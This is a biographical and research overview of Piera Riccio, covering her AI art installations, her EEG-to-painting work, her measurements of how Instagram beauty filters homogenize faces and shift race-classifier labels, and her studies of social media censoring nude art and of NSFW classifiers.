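# Piera Riccio: education, doctoral research and work on how AI represents people

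## Studies, early art projects and the doctorate in Alicante

Piera Riccio is an Italian engineer and artist who studies how artificial intelligence alters, censors and generates images of people. She is known mainly for her research on beauty filters, the augmented-reality effects that detect a face in a selfie and make it look more attractive, and on how social media platforms remove nude art. She later studied the pictures of people that AI models generate from written descriptions. She completed her doctorate in Spain in 2025. By January 2026 she was at the University of Amsterdam, according to *ImageSet2Text*, her paper with Galati and colleagues on describing large sets of images in words.

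Riccio received a bachelor's degree in Cinema and Media Engineering from the Politecnico di Torino in 2018, according to the ELLIS Alicante profile *Piera Riccio*. In 2021 she completed a double master's degree with a single thesis, studying ICT for Smart Societies in Turin and Data Science and Engineering at Télécom Paris–EURECOM in France.

Riccio was making art well before she finished any of her degrees. In 2015 she became art director of FateCinema, which metaLAB (at) Harvard's *Piera Riccio* describes as an open-air film laboratory held every August in southern Italy. According to the call for the 2026 edition on FilmFreeway, a site where film-makers submit work to festivals, ten directors spend a week in the village of San Potito Sannitico making short films with its residents.

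In the summer of 2017 Riccio interned at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society, where, according to her re:publica speaker biography, *Piera Riccio*, she made a short film about AI. That summer she also helped found no:topia, an international art collective that grew out of a workshop on AI and art at metaLAB, a Harvard group that works between the arts and technology. She returned to metaLAB as an affiliate in 2020.

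### AI Oracle

The collective's main work is *AI Oracle*, an installation about machines that decide who gets which job. It began as an attempt to turn an academic paper on bias in machine learning into something people outside universities could walk into. Shirley Ogolla, a social scientist and artist who co-wrote the paper and produced the installation, explains this in *How we use art for academic knowledge transfer* (2021), a post for HIIG, a Berlin institute that researches the internet. She later co-wrote one of Riccio's studies of beauty filters.

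For the 2018 edition of re:publica, a Berlin conference on digital society, the collective planned an installation where visitors would take a number and wait their turn, as at a butcher's. They would then climb into an almost transparent cube that hung half a metre above the ground and was meant to recall a slaughterhouse. The story, described in re:publica's *Installation* (2018), is set in 2081, when AI farms humans for data much as humans farm animals. Inside the cube, LED lights pass over the visitor's body as if to scan it. Ars Electronica's *Highlight* (2021) also describes a robotic voice that welcomes the visitor. The machine then appears to go through a long list of personal data and announces the visitor's future job. Barbara Gruber, who interviewed Ogolla for the Goethe-Institut in *It's about human bias, amplified by technology*, mentions health records, credit scores, dating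 accounts and data about pets. The jobs include junk data collector and clone educator.

The work used no AI. Voices, sounds and lights simulated the scan, and Ogolla told Gruber that it was "just randomised". The credits list Riccio as artist and interaction advisor. Moody Kablawi programmed the interaction, and Vincenzo Werner designed the structure.

The collective was open about the trick, and the re:publica programme explicitly called the scanning fake. Even so, Ogolla, who liked to sit beside the cube and watch people go in, recalls that many of them thought the machine had pulled the data from their phones. This is an artist's recollection, with no count to support it. If it is right, the piece worked better as a demonstration of misplaced trust than as one of bias. Its random verdicts could not discriminate against anyone, but visitors could experience their own readiness to believe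 the machine. The version the collective planned for 2021 would have used real input from a webcam, which would have read the visitor pixel by pixel and sent the result to three screens.

After re:publica the collective exhibited *AI Oracle* at the Futurium museum in Berlin and presented it in Italy and Israel. Ars Electronica, the Austrian festival of art and technology, gave it a half-hour slot on 25 August 2021. The German federal ministry of education and research had given the collective an award in 2019, and the Goethe-Institut in Australia funded work on a touring version.

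### Paintings from brain signals

Riccio's next project involved real machine learning. She spent about six months on it at Oslo Metropolitan University, where she was a research assistant in 2021, as part of FeLT (Futures of Living Technologies), which brought the university's AI researchers together with its art and design groups. The project became the thesis for her two master's degrees, *Design of a Brain-Computer Interface to translate emotional states into original paintings* (2021), supervised by Juan Carlos De Martin in Turin, Stefano Nichele in Oslo and Maria A. Zuluaga at EURECOM. It also led to two papers. *AI-based artistic representation of emotions from EEG signals* (Riccio, Bergaust and colleagues, 2021) discussed fairness and aesthetics and was presented at the Politics of the Machines conference in Berlin. *Translating emotions from EEG to visual arts* (Riccio, Galati and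 colleagues, 2022) covered the technical work and was presented in Madrid at EvoMUSART, a conference on AI in music and art.

The system turns an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, into a painting meant to express what the person felt. Riccio and her co-authors preferred brain signals to faces or voices partly because people can fake a smile. They also assumed that a bodily signal would carry less cultural bias, but admitted that they had no evidence either way.

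Most of the work used SEED-IV, a public dataset in which 15 people wore 62 electrodes and watched 72 short film clips chosen to make them happy, sad, afraid or neutral. Riccio also made her own recordings with an off-the-shelf eight-electrode headband. She had only one test subject because pandemic rules kept her from inviting more people indoors.

The software cuts each recording into four-second windows and splits the signal into five frequency bands. For every electrode and every band it then computes one number, the differential entropy. If the signal follows a bell curve with variance σ², this is

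h = ½ log(2πeσ²).

Everything in the formula except σ² is a constant, so the number measures how strong the band is at that electrode, on a logarithmic scale. With 62 electrodes and five bands, each window of SEED-IV has 310 numbers.

These go into a classifier, a model that assigns an input to one of several categories. It learns from recordings already labelled with an emotion. Riccio's classifier, a Regularized Graph Neural Network, treats the electrodes as points in a network and accounts for their positions on the head. Normally one would keep only the category it chooses, such as "sadness". Riccio thought a single word was too poor a description of a feeling, so her system instead takes 50 numbers from inside the classifier. They contain information about the emotion and some of what was peculiar to that recording.

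The picture comes from a generative adversarial network (GAN), a type of model that learns from examples to produce new images and was common before today's text-to-image systems. A GAN trains two networks against each other. The generator makes paintings and the discriminator tries to tell them from real ones, so the generator has to make more convincing paintings as the discriminator improves. The generator receives the 50 numbers from the brain signal, along with 512 random numbers for variety. With the headband recordings, Riccio kept the random numbers fixed and changed only the emotion, and often got the same scene in a different mood. A green garden under a fairly clear sky gained heavy grey clouds for the class that combined fear, anger and disgust, and became a brownish storm for sadness.

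The GAN was trained on WikiArt Emotions, a public collection of paintings whose emotional labels come from a survey of viewers. After preparation, this gave about 2,500 images. The brain recordings in SEED-IV are linked to the paintings only by emotion label, not individually. The four classes of paintings are happiness, sadness, fear and anger, but SEED-IV has "neutral" instead of anger. By elimination, the "anger" paintings seem to correspond to the neutral recordings.

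The classifier reached 81% accuracy on recordings held back from training, all from the one SEED-IV participant whose signals were used in the main experiment. On the headband recordings, which had three classes of emotion, a first classifier reached only about 50%, compared with 33% for guessing. Riccio then combined three classifiers, each built to distinguish two of the classes, and got 79%.

Riccio, Galati and colleagues put 96 of the paintings online and asked visitors to rate each one from 0 to 5 for each of the four emotions. They analysed 10,285 answers from 532 people, and counted an answer as correct if the highest rating went to the emotion the painting was meant to express. They also added up all the votes for each painting to see how the crowd as a whole had read it.

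| Intended emotion | Correct single answers | Paintings read correctly by the crowd |
|---|---|---|
| Sadness | about 58% | 100% |
| Fear | about 58% | 91.7% |
| Happiness | about 58% | 79.2% |
| Anger | about 22% | 29.2% |

Guessing would give roughly 25% in the first column, so viewers did well on three emotions and no better than chance on anger. They probably relied largely on colour. They tended to mistake angry paintings without strong reds for sad or fearful ones, and most of them labelled one "happy" painting with a lot of red as fearful or angry. Data preparation may have strengthened these links between colour and emotion, because the researchers had used colour palettes to find and delete stylistic outliers.

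The survey supports the claim that the paintings convey emotions, but it provides little evidence about the role of the brain signals. A generator that received only the word "sadness" might have done just as well, and the researchers write that the word alone would have steered it more effectively. They accepted weaker steering to get richer pictures, a reasonable artistic choice that the survey could not test.

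The bigger obstacle to using the system in public was that it needed separate training for each person. When Riccio trained the classifier on several people at once, without the long tuning its inventors had done, accuracy fell to around 50%. Training the generator took days even for small images, so the system could hardly produce a painting for a museum visitor during their visit.

The Berlin paper is more speculative. Riccio, Bergaust and colleagues point out that WikiArt Emotions consists mainly of Western art, so the generated paintings follow Western conventions. They suggest that the system could help in art therapy for people who cannot hold a brush, but say that no experiment has confirmed this. They also notice that the human figures come out deformed, and wonder whether AI might be "freer" than people from canonical ideas of beauty. This last idea is hard to accept because they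 attribute the deformations to scarce and varied training data, which points to a failure to draw symmetrical bodies rather than freedom from an ideal of symmetry. Riccio remained interested in whose idea of beauty an AI system reproduces.

At the end of her master's thesis, Riccio proposed an installation to show how negative emotions distort the way people see themselves. She tied this problem to social media, where people are constantly exposed to images of others. A visitor would have a portrait taken with a neutral expression, put on the headband, and watch a landscape slowly deform in virtual reality. The visitor would then take home the portrait, restyled with a painting generated from the recording.

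### The doctorate

In November 2021, Riccio began a doctorate on social media at ELLIS Alicante. ELLIS, the European Laboratory for Learning and Intelligent Systems, is a pan-European network of AI research units with a shared doctoral programme. The Alicante unit, the first in Spain, is an independent non-profit foundation that calls itself the Institute of Human-Centered AI. Its research includes the effects of AI on society and culture.

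According to ELLIS's *Piera Riccio*, the original project was titled "Investigating and preventing harmful cultural implications of AI in social media". It started from the observation that platforms use algorithms to select and moderate what people see, to offer automatic editing tools, and to boost or hinder posts and users. Riccio wanted to find out how far this amplifies existing inequalities between women and men, and to rethink how platforms use AI. Filters and moderation both fit that plan. Riccio later added image generators, which were not in the plan, as the third subject of the thesis.

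Riccio's thesis, *Human aesthetics under the representational power of Artificial Intelligence*, lists her supervisors as Nuria Oliver at ELLIS Alicante, Thomas Hofmann at ETH Zurich and Miguel Ángel Lozano Ortega at the University of Alicante. The notice of the defence names Francisco Escolano, a co-author of some of her papers, instead of Lozano. The funding came partly from the Banc Sabadell Foundation and partly from a grant by the regional government of Valencia to the ELLIS Alicante foundation.

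She spent part of this period outside Alicante. In 2023 she worked with a research group in Zurich. She also spent time at the University of Osaka with Noa Garcia, whose research, according to ELLIS Alicante's *Noa Garcia*, combines computer vision and language processing with fairness and art. Garcia became a co-author of *ImageSet2Text*. Riccio also taught university-level machine learning in Lilongwe, Malawi, with the organisation TReND in Africa.

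ELLIS had scheduled the doctorate to end in November 2024, but Riccio defended the thesis on 22 September 2025 at the University of Alicante's city site. Nanne van Noord and Meeyoung Cha were the external reviewers.

Riccio places the thesis in cultural analytics, a field that uses computation to study large collections of cultural material such as images. The media theorist Lev Manovich did much to shape the field. Its premise is that some patterns are visible only across thousands of pictures. The method therefore requires large collections of suitable pictures, and for parts of her work Riccio had to build these herself.

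## Measuring what beauty filters do to faces

Riccio first needed a collection of filtered faces. A beauty filter finds a face, locates the eyes, nose, mouth and other features, and draws over them in real time. By 2022 Instagram offered thousands of these filters, mostly made by its users, and they made much the same changes. They smoothed the skin and evened out its colour, made the eyes almond-shaped, the lips full and the nose small, and raised the cheekbones.

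Psychologists and sociologists had surveyed people about filters, but hardly anyone had measured the filters themselves. Most filters worked only on a live camera image inside the app, and the platforms kept the code secret. Taking selfies from Instagram without consent would have been unethical, and a filtered selfie is of limited use without the unfiltered original. Some computer scientists had imitated filters instead, but their imitations could not show what Instagram's own filters did. One group retouched photographs of 600 people with commercial software, and another pasted sunglasses and dog noses onto existing pictures.

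### OpenFilter

Riccio, Psomas and colleagues (2022) solved this with *OpenFilter*, which makes the app treat a stored photograph as a live selfie. They presented the tool at NeurIPS 2022, a leading machine learning conference. The co-authors were Bill Psomas of the National Technical University of Athens; Francesco Galati of EURECOM, who had also worked on the brain-signal paintings; Francisco Escolano; and Riccio's supervisors, Hofmann and Oliver.

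OpenFilter runs Instagram in an emulator, a program that imitates an Android phone on a computer. The researcher chooses a filter in the app. A virtual webcam feeds a stored photograph into the emulated phone's camera, the app applies the filter, and the computer saves the result. An auto-clicker presses the buttons and moves on to the next photograph. Each picture takes about four seconds on a laptop, so a collection of 100,000 faces takes roughly five days.

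Riccio and her co-authors used it to make two datasets. FairBeauty is a filtered copy of FairFace, a public collection of 108,501 face photographs chosen for diversity of race, gender and age. They applied each of eight Instagram filters to an equal share of the photographs. B-LFW is a filtered copy of Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a collection of more than 13,000 news photographs of public figures that researchers use to test face recognition. For B-LFW, they applied different filters to different photographs of the same person, as might happen on a real Instagram account.

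The researchers chose the eight filters for their popularity, which they judged from magazine articles and Instagram trends. They included "Just Baby", "Caramel Macchiato" and "big city life". OpenFilter handles pictures up to 512 by 512 pixels, and the FairFace photographs are smaller, at around 300 pixels. Skin smoothing is less visible at that size, so the filters probably change a sharp phone selfie more than they changed these pictures.

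That would now be hard to check, because Meta (2024) announced that it would remove effects made by outside creators from its apps on 14 January 2025. These should include all eight filters, so FairBeauty and B-LFW are now a historical record as well as research tools.

### Similarity and recognition

Riccio and her co-authors suspected that filters homogenize faces, meaning that they make different people look more alike. To test this they used face recognition models. Such a model turns a photograph x into a list of numbers f(x), called an embedding, and has learned to give similar lists to photographs of the same person. The distance between two faces is then the ordinary straight-line distance between their embeddings:

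d(x, x′) = ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖.

For each of six models, the researchers drew 500 pairs of photographs from FairFace, 3,000 pairs in all. They measured the distance between the two originals and then between the two filtered copies. They ignored which filter each picture had received, so most pairs combined two different filters, which made the test harder to pass than if every picture had the same one.

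The filtered faces were closer together on average in all six models. Paired t-tests gave values between −8.4 and −30.6, far too large to attribute to chance. With 500 pairs, though, even a small effect can be statistically significant. Dividing each t value by √500 gives the effect size. The average drop in distance was about 0.4 to 0.7 standard deviations of the pair-by-pair changes in five models and 1.4 in the sixth, which are moderate to large effects.

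For comparison, Riccio and colleagues blurred the original photographs at two strengths and pixelated them to 64 by 64 pixels. This also made the faces more similar, in some models by about as much as the filters did. It is therefore unclear whether the filters moved noses and eyes toward one shape or only smoothed away skin detail that the models use to tell faces apart. Both would count as homogenization, but only more similar features would show a shared ideal of what a face should look like.

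The researchers used LFW to test whether filters that make strangers look more alike also confuse face recognition. Three recent models had to decide whether two photographs showed the same person. The researchers applied each of the eight filters separately to the whole dataset and compared the results with those for B-LFW, which mixes the filters.

| Accuracy (%) | CurricularFace | MagFace | ElasticFace |
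|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 99.80 | 99.82 | 99.80 |
| Mildest single filter | 99.33 | 99.49 | 99.67 |
| Most damaging filter ("big city life") | 96.06 | 96.23 | 96.18 |
| Mixed filters (B-LFW) | 99.38 | 99.63 | 99.57 |

They concluded that beauty filters do not generally hinder recognition. This is compatible with homogenization, because filters can make different people's faces more similar while leaving them less alike than two photographs of one person. The finding also makes sense because people use filters to look better while still looking like themselves. Riccio's thesis later treats filters as a kind of extension of the body.

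Although these accuracies are close to 100%, the error rates differ widely. CurricularFace made errors on 0.20% of the unfiltered pairs, 0.62% of those in B-LFW and 3.94% of those with "big city life", nearly twenty times the unfiltered rate. That increase hardly matters for a phone's photo album, but it could matter a lot for a police search.

Two of the three models also did better with mixed filters than with any single filter, which is odd if filters only add noise. This may be because a single filter gives everyone in the dataset the same look, making different people easier to confuse.

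A larger study from the University of Notre Dame offers some support for this. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework*, Ozturk, Conwill and colleagues (2025) used OpenFilter to apply 125 filters from Instagram, Snapchat and the Chinese apps Meitu and Pitu to 3,000 photographs of 1,000 people, taken under controlled conditions. The filters mainly changed the similarity scores between different people when both photographs had the same filter, and between photographs of the same person when only one had a filter.

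They measured recognition with d′ ("d-prime"), which compares the average similarity of same-person pairs, X̄₁, with that of different-person pairs, X̄₂, relative to the spread of each:

d′ = (X̄₁ − X̄₂) / √((σ₁² + σ₂²)/2).

A higher value means the model separates the two kinds of pair more cleanly. The best of their five models scored 12.66 without filters. The five least harmful Instagram filters barely changed this, with an average of 12.06, but the five most harmful lowered it to 4.59.

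This does not contradict Riccio's result, because most of the worst filters did something different. They warped the face drastically, often for a joke. Filters that changed only colour did little harm, and the Chinese apps, which mainly offered light makeup and colour changes, had much milder effects. Changes to the face's geometry mattered more than the number of pixels altered. On Instagram, the filters that changed the most pixels did less damage on average than those that changed the fewest. This suggests that "big city life", which strongly changed both colours and features, did its damage mainly through the features.

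Ozturk and colleagues also criticize choosing filters by popularity, because popularity does not last. The criticism is fair, and eight filters are too few to represent a platform. The 2022 finding should be limited to popular beauty filters, which mostly preserved identity. Some other filters do not, though even these may preserve more of it than the scores indicate. Ozturk and colleagues trained a simple linear correction for each of the five worst Instagram filters, and it eliminated more than nine-tenths of the missed matches at one of their two thresholds, so the embedding still contained the information needed to identify the person.

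### Which faces became "white"

If filters make faces look more alike, they may also make them look more like white people's faces. Riccio and Oliver (2022) examined this possibility in *Racial Bias in the Beautyverse*, a short paper presented at a workshop of ECCV 2022, a European computer vision conference. They use "Beautyverse" to mean the ideals of beauty built into filters.

They took 5,000 FairFace photographs from each of the dataset's seven racial groups and ran two race classifiers on the originals and the filtered copies. One classifier came from DeepFace, a software library for analysing faces. The other, also called FairFace, was released with the dataset. A race classifier gives a face a score for each racial category and picks the category with the highest score.

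The average score for "white" rose in every group with both classifiers. With DeepFace it rose by 7.6 percentage points for Middle Eastern faces, 6.1 for Latino, 5.0 for Indian, 4.4 for White, 3.6 for Southeast Asian, 3.2 for East Asian and 2.9 for Black faces. With FairFace the rises ranged from 0.6 points for Southeast Asian faces to 5.1 for White faces.

The FairFace figures from this paper deserve little weight. The classifier correctly identified only 15.7% of the unfiltered Southeast Asian faces, and Riccio and Oliver noticed that it already tended to label unfiltered faces as "white". They asked how much of the bias came from the filters and how much from the classifiers.

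Riccio returned to the problem with Julien Colin, Oliver and Shirley Ogolla, her colleague from the art collective. Their paper, *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall, Who Is the Whitest of All?*, appeared in the journal Social Media + Society in 2024. According to ELLIS Alicante's *The Beautyverse*, it ranks in the top 5% of research tracked by the company Altmetric for online attention.

This time they selected 3,164 photographs that resembled selfies, each with one face looking roughly straight at the camera, with about 450 from each group, balanced by gender. FairFace now recognized 72.1% of the unfiltered Southeast Asian faces. Better photographs may account for some of the improvement, but it is so large that something may have gone wrong in the earlier run. In 2022 FairFace had recognized Latino faces more accurately after filtering, but in 2024 it recognized them much less accurately after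 filtering.

The new study also included blurred photographs, again at two strengths, to test whether a classifier would label a face "white" merely because it had lost detail. The table gives the percentage of each group labelled white. For blurred faces, it uses whichever strength produced more "white" labels. DeepFace has a single Asian category, so its figures for that category appear twice.

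| Group | FairFace: original → filtered | FairFace: blurred | DeepFace: original → filtered | DeepFace: blurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latino Hispanic | 8.2 → 34.1 | 14.4 | 19.2 → 35.0 | 25.6 |
| Middle Eastern | 16.0 → 35.0 | 24.1 | 29.5 → 45.0 | 36.0 |
| Indian | 0.9 → 5.7 | 1.6 | 3.9 → 10.9 | 9.1 |
| East Asian | 0.2 → 2.7 | 2.1 | 7.9 → 10.0 | 14.4 |
| Southeast Asian | 0.2 → 2.2 | 1.1 | 7.9 → 10.0 | 14.4 |
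| Black | 0.4 → 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.2 → 3.5 | 4.5 |
| White | 78.5 → 84.4 | 81.4 | 65.9 → 72.7 | 67.2 |

Of 450 original Latino faces, the FairFace classifier would label about 307 Latino and 37 white. After filtering, it would label only 194 Latino and 153 white. The "white" category gained about as many faces as the Latino category lost, and the total for the other categories hardly changed. If filters only made faces harder to classify, the errors would probably be spread over several categories. Blurring also raised the number of "white" labels, but only to about 65, which leaves nearly 90 faces that loss of detail does not seem to explain. The shift was larger for Latino women than for Latino men.

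The evidence is much weaker for some other groups. The difference between filtered and blurred East Asian faces in FairFace is about three people. Blurring led DeepFace to classify more Asian and Black faces as white than the beauty filters did. The paper concludes that filters push faces of all races towards white standards, but its controls support this clearly only for Latino and Middle Eastern faces, and less strongly for Indian ones.

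The researchers then tried to find out which changes were responsible. They used an attribution method, which covers parts of a picture in many ways and records how much the classifier's score changes each time. This produces a map of the areas that most affect the score. They kept the top 5% of pixels and compared each original's map with that of its filtered copy.

They hypothesized that when a filter changed a face's label to "white", the classifier might be using different parts of the face or parts that the filter had brightened. The FairFace results gave some support to both hypotheses. FairFace's two maps shared 42% of their important pixels when the label changed to "white", compared with 47.7% when it classified the race correctly both times. The important areas had also brightened more when the label changed. With DeepFace, neither difference was statistically significant overall.

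For Latino and Middle Eastern faces, the groups with the most changed labels, both differences were smaller. The researchers inferred that altered eyes, noses and mouths must contribute to the label changes as well as brightening. They showed two examples in which FairFace used the same region, the eyes or the nose, before and after filtering, and its label changed even though that region had not been brightened.

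This is plausible, but it is an argument by elimination. A more direct test would restore the original skin colour to a filtered face while keeping the new features, and then do the reverse. The paired photographs in FairBeauty would allow this without access to the filters.

### What a race label can show

Even if the shift is real, at least for some groups, it would not necessarily show that filters embed a white standard of beauty. The classifier's "white" category is a statistical pattern learned from labelled photographs, and it may depend on crude cues. *One Label, One Billion Faces* (2021), a study of race categories in face datasets, found that classifiers agreed most often about people labelled White when those people were blond. A filter that lightens a picture could therefore move the classifier's result towards "white" without making the face look European to a person.

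Of the changes the filters make, paler skin, a narrower nose and lighter eyes fit the idea of a white ideal, but fuller lips fit it less well. Riccio and Oliver respond that fashion often takes features from other ethnic groups and admires them only on white faces. That may well be true, but a race classifier cannot show it. Riccio and her co-authors also acknowledge that the preference for fair skin in India and East Asia has local as well as colonial roots. A filter that lightens skin could reflect either tradition, or both.

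Filter makers can reproduce a racial ideal without meaning to, because a filter that shrinks the nose has the same effect on the face whatever the reason for it. In Coveteur's *Meet the Designer Behind Instagram’s Most Famous Filters*, Sasha Soul, who seems to have made three of the eight filters, explains the wish to draw attention away from skin imperfections, dark circles and a nose that the phone's front camera enlarges, and does not mention race.

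Riccio later co-wrote a much broader criticism of race labels, a paper for ICML 2025, another leading machine learning conference. In *Position*, Doh, Höltgen and colleagues (2025) call the categorization of race in machine learning a flawed premise. They argue that the usual categories come from the United States and make little sense in much of the world, including Europe. They also argue that fixed categories erase people of mixed race and encourage the old belief that race is a biological fact.

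The lay summary of *Position* recommends dropping the categories and studying the traits, such as skin tone, facial features, language or nationality, that lead to discrimination in a particular place. It also recommends that researchers choose these traits with the affected communities.

This is a problem for the filter studies, which depend on seven such categories. Riccio had already described the labels in her thesis as a "non-ideal choice", made because the available classifiers offered nothing else. The problem is worst for the most striking result, because "Latino Hispanic" covers people who look very different from one another, and FairFace labelled 13.4% of the unfiltered White faces as Latino. Small changes to the faces may therefore be enough to make the classifier relabel many of them.

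The results still have some value despite this criticism. The researchers compared each face with itself, using the same classifier both times, so even a badly drawn category can show that the filter changed something in a consistent direction. Measuring skin lightness, nose width and eye size before and after filtering would show more clearly what changed. But without any group labels, nobody would have noticed that the filters affected some groups far more than others.

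Later work on TikTok comes closer to this kind of measurement. *Filters of Identity* (Doh, Canali and Oliver, 2025) summarizes the researchers' study of Bold Glamour, a filter so realistic that its changes are hard to spot. They compared individual facial features before and after the filter was applied and found lighter skin, smaller noses, larger eyes and fuller lips, which they describe as Western standards. This extends Riccio's findings to another platform, although Oliver worked on both projects and the objection about lips applies here too.

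Bold Glamour also classifies the user as a man or a woman and alters the face accordingly. Its error rate is higher for some racial groups, especially for Black women. A misclassified user may receive changes meant for the other gender and has no way to correct the filter. Bold Glamour applies two ideals of beauty, one for men and one for women, whereas the eight filters in FairBeauty raised a question about a single ideal for everyone.

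None of these experiments asked people what race they saw in a filtered face. The best-known ELLIS Alicante study that showed filtered faces to human judges was by Aditya Gulati and colleagues, not Riccio, and it examined the attractiveness halo effect, the tendency to credit good-looking people with other virtues. In 2024 they asked 2,748 participants to rate photographs of 462 people with and without beauty filters. Riccio recounts in her thesis that participants found the filtered people more attractive, intelligent and trustworthy.

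## Censorship of nude art on social media

Riccio began studying beauty filters and the removal of nude art from social media at the same time. ELLIS Alicante dates her first paper on the removals, *Algorithmic Censorship of Art*, to June 2022, three weeks before *OpenFilter*. In it, she, José Luis Oliver, Francisco Escolano and Nuria Oliver set out a research agenda, which they presented at a conference on computational creativity. Most research on AI and creativity dealt with programs that make art or help people make it. The four were interested in a less obvious influence, the moderation software that removes nudes and so inhibits the artists who make them. They wanted to study it from a cultural and gender perspective, drawing on the humanities as well as computer science.

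Riccio later argued that art depends on creators, critics, the market and the public, and that historically none of the four was permanently in charge. On social media, algorithms do part of the critic's job without giving reasons, and Riccio (2024), in *Representations of the Human Body in the AI Era*, places the market at the top. Artists also had powerful patrons before social media. Her thesis gives the example of Michelangelo, who painted nudes in the Sistine Chapel while working for the popes and put the work at risk of destruction.

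### How platforms moderate nudity

Content moderation is how an online platform checks material against its rules and restricts or removes it. At first, people reviewed posts themselves. Platforms automated much of the work because there were too many posts for people to review, and because of concern about how constant exposure to disturbing images affected moderators.

Early programs for detecting nudity estimated how much of a picture was skin. They were unreliable with unusual lighting and differences in skin colour, and could mistake a picture of someone in a bikini for pornography, especially if the person was large. Today's NSFW ("not safe for work") classifiers are neural networks that learn from example pictures. Riccio cites a press report that automatic systems accounted for 99.2% of Facebook's removals of nudity and sexual activity in the first quarter of 2020.

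A platform can delete a picture, or leave it up but hide it from searches and recommendations. Users call the second practice shadow-banning, and often do not know it is happening to them. In *Art Censorship on Social Media*, a public call for censored artworks, ELLIS Alicante researchers complained that Facebook was shadow-banning the call itself. Since December 2022, Instagram has let users see when it does not recommend their posts to non-followers, according to the art magazine Hyperallergic.

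Riccio writes "content moderation" for ordinary posts and "censorship" for art. Her definition of censorship comes from a dictionary of media studies and covers any regime that regulates what people publicly express or exhibit. She acknowledges that this includes the moderation of ordinary posts, but she reserves the word for art because content creators earn their living from the platforms' business model, whereas artists mainly need an audience and often want to challenge accepted norms. She admits that the two groups can be hard to tell apart. The word is also political, since a few private companies now decide what is obscene for people worldwide, a power that once belonged to states.

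She also says that censors in the past usually removed an artwork after the public had seen it, while a platform can block a picture as the artist posts it. Historically, she argues, this kind of advance censorship mostly affected women and racial minorities, who never got the chance to exhibit.

### Interviews with censored artists

Riccio worked with the campaign Don't Delete Art to find artists whose work platforms had removed. The campaign began around 2020, and three organisations that defend free expression, the National Coalition Against Censorship, Freemuse and the Artists at Risk Connection, run it with a few artists. One of these artists told Jillian York of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, that the campaign deals mostly with Meta because visual artists tend to use image-based platforms.

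In a May 2023 manifesto, the campaign Don't Delete Art (2023) demanded that artists have a say in moderation decisions. A month later, The Art Newspaper (2023) reported that its members would gather outside major museums in New York for a day of action. The campaign was still active in April 2026, when eShe (2026) described a webinar on the female body in digital culture that had the campaign as a partner. Riccio also took her research to the wider public, and by November 2023, while a doctoral student at ELLIS Alicante, she had taken part in Algorithmic Societies, a programme on AI ethics and policy at the CCCB, a cultural centre in Barcelona.

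Riccio, Hofmann and Oliver (2024) report on interviews with 14 visual artists who had been censored online. They published the study, *Exposed or Erased*, at CHI, a leading conference on how people use computers. Eight of the artists came from Don't Delete Art's database, three from an earlier study by the group and one through contacts in Zurich. Riccio approached the other two on Instagram, where they had complained publicly about censorship. Most of the 14 were photographers or painters, but they also included a choreographer and an art historian. They had ties to nine countries, mainly Western ones. Riccio talked to each for about an hour and sorted what they said into 55 themes.

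Thirteen of the 14 artists said that they did not understand why platforms had censored their work. Several thought that software confused art with pornography, and most saw a commercial motive, since accounts with many followers seemed to be moderated less strictly. Half blamed American puritanism. Five suspected other users of reporting their pictures to harass them, and a few believed that one offence put an artist on a blacklist. These theories are better evidence of the artists' confusion than of how moderation works, but leaked documents support part of the commercial theory, showing that Facebook exempted some popular users from its normal moderation.

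The consequences were often financial. One photographer had to stop doing business through Instagram. Another artist warns residency programmes that they may be unable to advertise the artist's work online. Some also feared losing the community that had formed around their art.

More than half of the artists had changed what they made, for example by switching from photography to another medium or making portraits instead of full figures. A painter who now avoids nudes told Riccio, "It's like the media is inside my mind now." Others post only teasers on the big platforms and send people to Patreon or OnlyFans for the rest, although two artists worried that viewers there would mistake their art for sex work. Four objected to blurring or cropping pictures to get them past the software because they felt this ruined the work. About half had also responded by making art about censorship. One of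 them said the idea was to obey the letter of the rules while protesting their spirit.

The interviews cannot show how common censorship is, because Riccio chose people who had experienced it and found most of them through a campaign against it. They are more useful as evidence of self-censorship, such as an artist's decision not to paint a nude, which a count of deleted posts would miss.

### Testing the classifiers

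Riccio, Curto and colleagues (2024) tested the theory that software confuses art with pornography. The platforms keep their own software secret, so the team used three public NSFW classifiers: NudeNet, Yahoo's OpenNSFW2, and Private Detector from the dating app Bumble. They presented this work in a separate paper, *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity*, at an ECCV 2024 workshop in Milan.

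Don't Delete Art gave the researchers 143 works by almost 80 artists that platforms had censored between 2016 and 2023. Instagram had censored at least 80 of them. The researchers added 3,173 nudes from WikiArt, an online art collection, and 3,043 pornographic pictures from Reddit. They counted all the art as safe, so each time a classifier flagged an artwork, they counted it as an error.

They also tried another approach with CLIP, a model that has learned from captioned pictures to match images with text. CLIP turns a picture and a phrase into embeddings, u and v, and measures how closely they match by their cosine similarity:

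cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖).

This allows "zero-shot" classification, in which the model sorts pictures into categories it wasn't trained on. The researchers wrote five labels for art, such as "Fine Art Nudity" and "Human Form in Art", and five for pornography, such as "Obscene Nudity" and "Adult Material". Each label counts towards art or pornography, and counts for more the better it matches the picture. The results improved as the researchers added labels, and the table shows the results with all ten.

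| Errors (%) | Censored works flagged | WikiArt nudes flagged | Pornography missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | 34.7 | 8.0 | 4.2 |
| OpenNSFW2 | 47.9 | 35.8 | 5.3 |
| Private Detector | 21.5 | 7.4 | 27.8 |
| CLIP with ten labels | 15.3 | 2.1 | 17.2 |

Platforms had already censored every work in the first column, so it does not show how often they remove contemporary art. Yet only 5 of the 143 works were flagged by all three classifiers, and 55 were flagged by none. The platforms may use stricter software, or the software may have improved since they censored the works. Some of the decisions may also not have involved a classifier, as the artists who blamed other users suspected.

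CLIP made fewer errors than Private Detector in every column. Its advantage over NudeNet is less clear. CLIP flagged fewer than half as many of the censored works as NudeNet did, but it missed about 520 pornographic pictures, while NudeNet missed about 130. A platform could also make NudeNet more lenient by raising the score at which it flags a picture. To show that CLIP is better, the researchers would have to compare the two at settings where both miss the same amount of pornography.

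Before turning to CLIP, the researchers further trained the three classifiers on WikiArt nudes and Reddit pornography. All three then correctly classified more than 95% of new pictures from those two sources, but around 60% of the censored works. Private Detector's accuracy on the censored works fell from 78.5% to 57.9%. Riccio and her co-authors concluded that visual information alone may not be enough to separate art from pornography.

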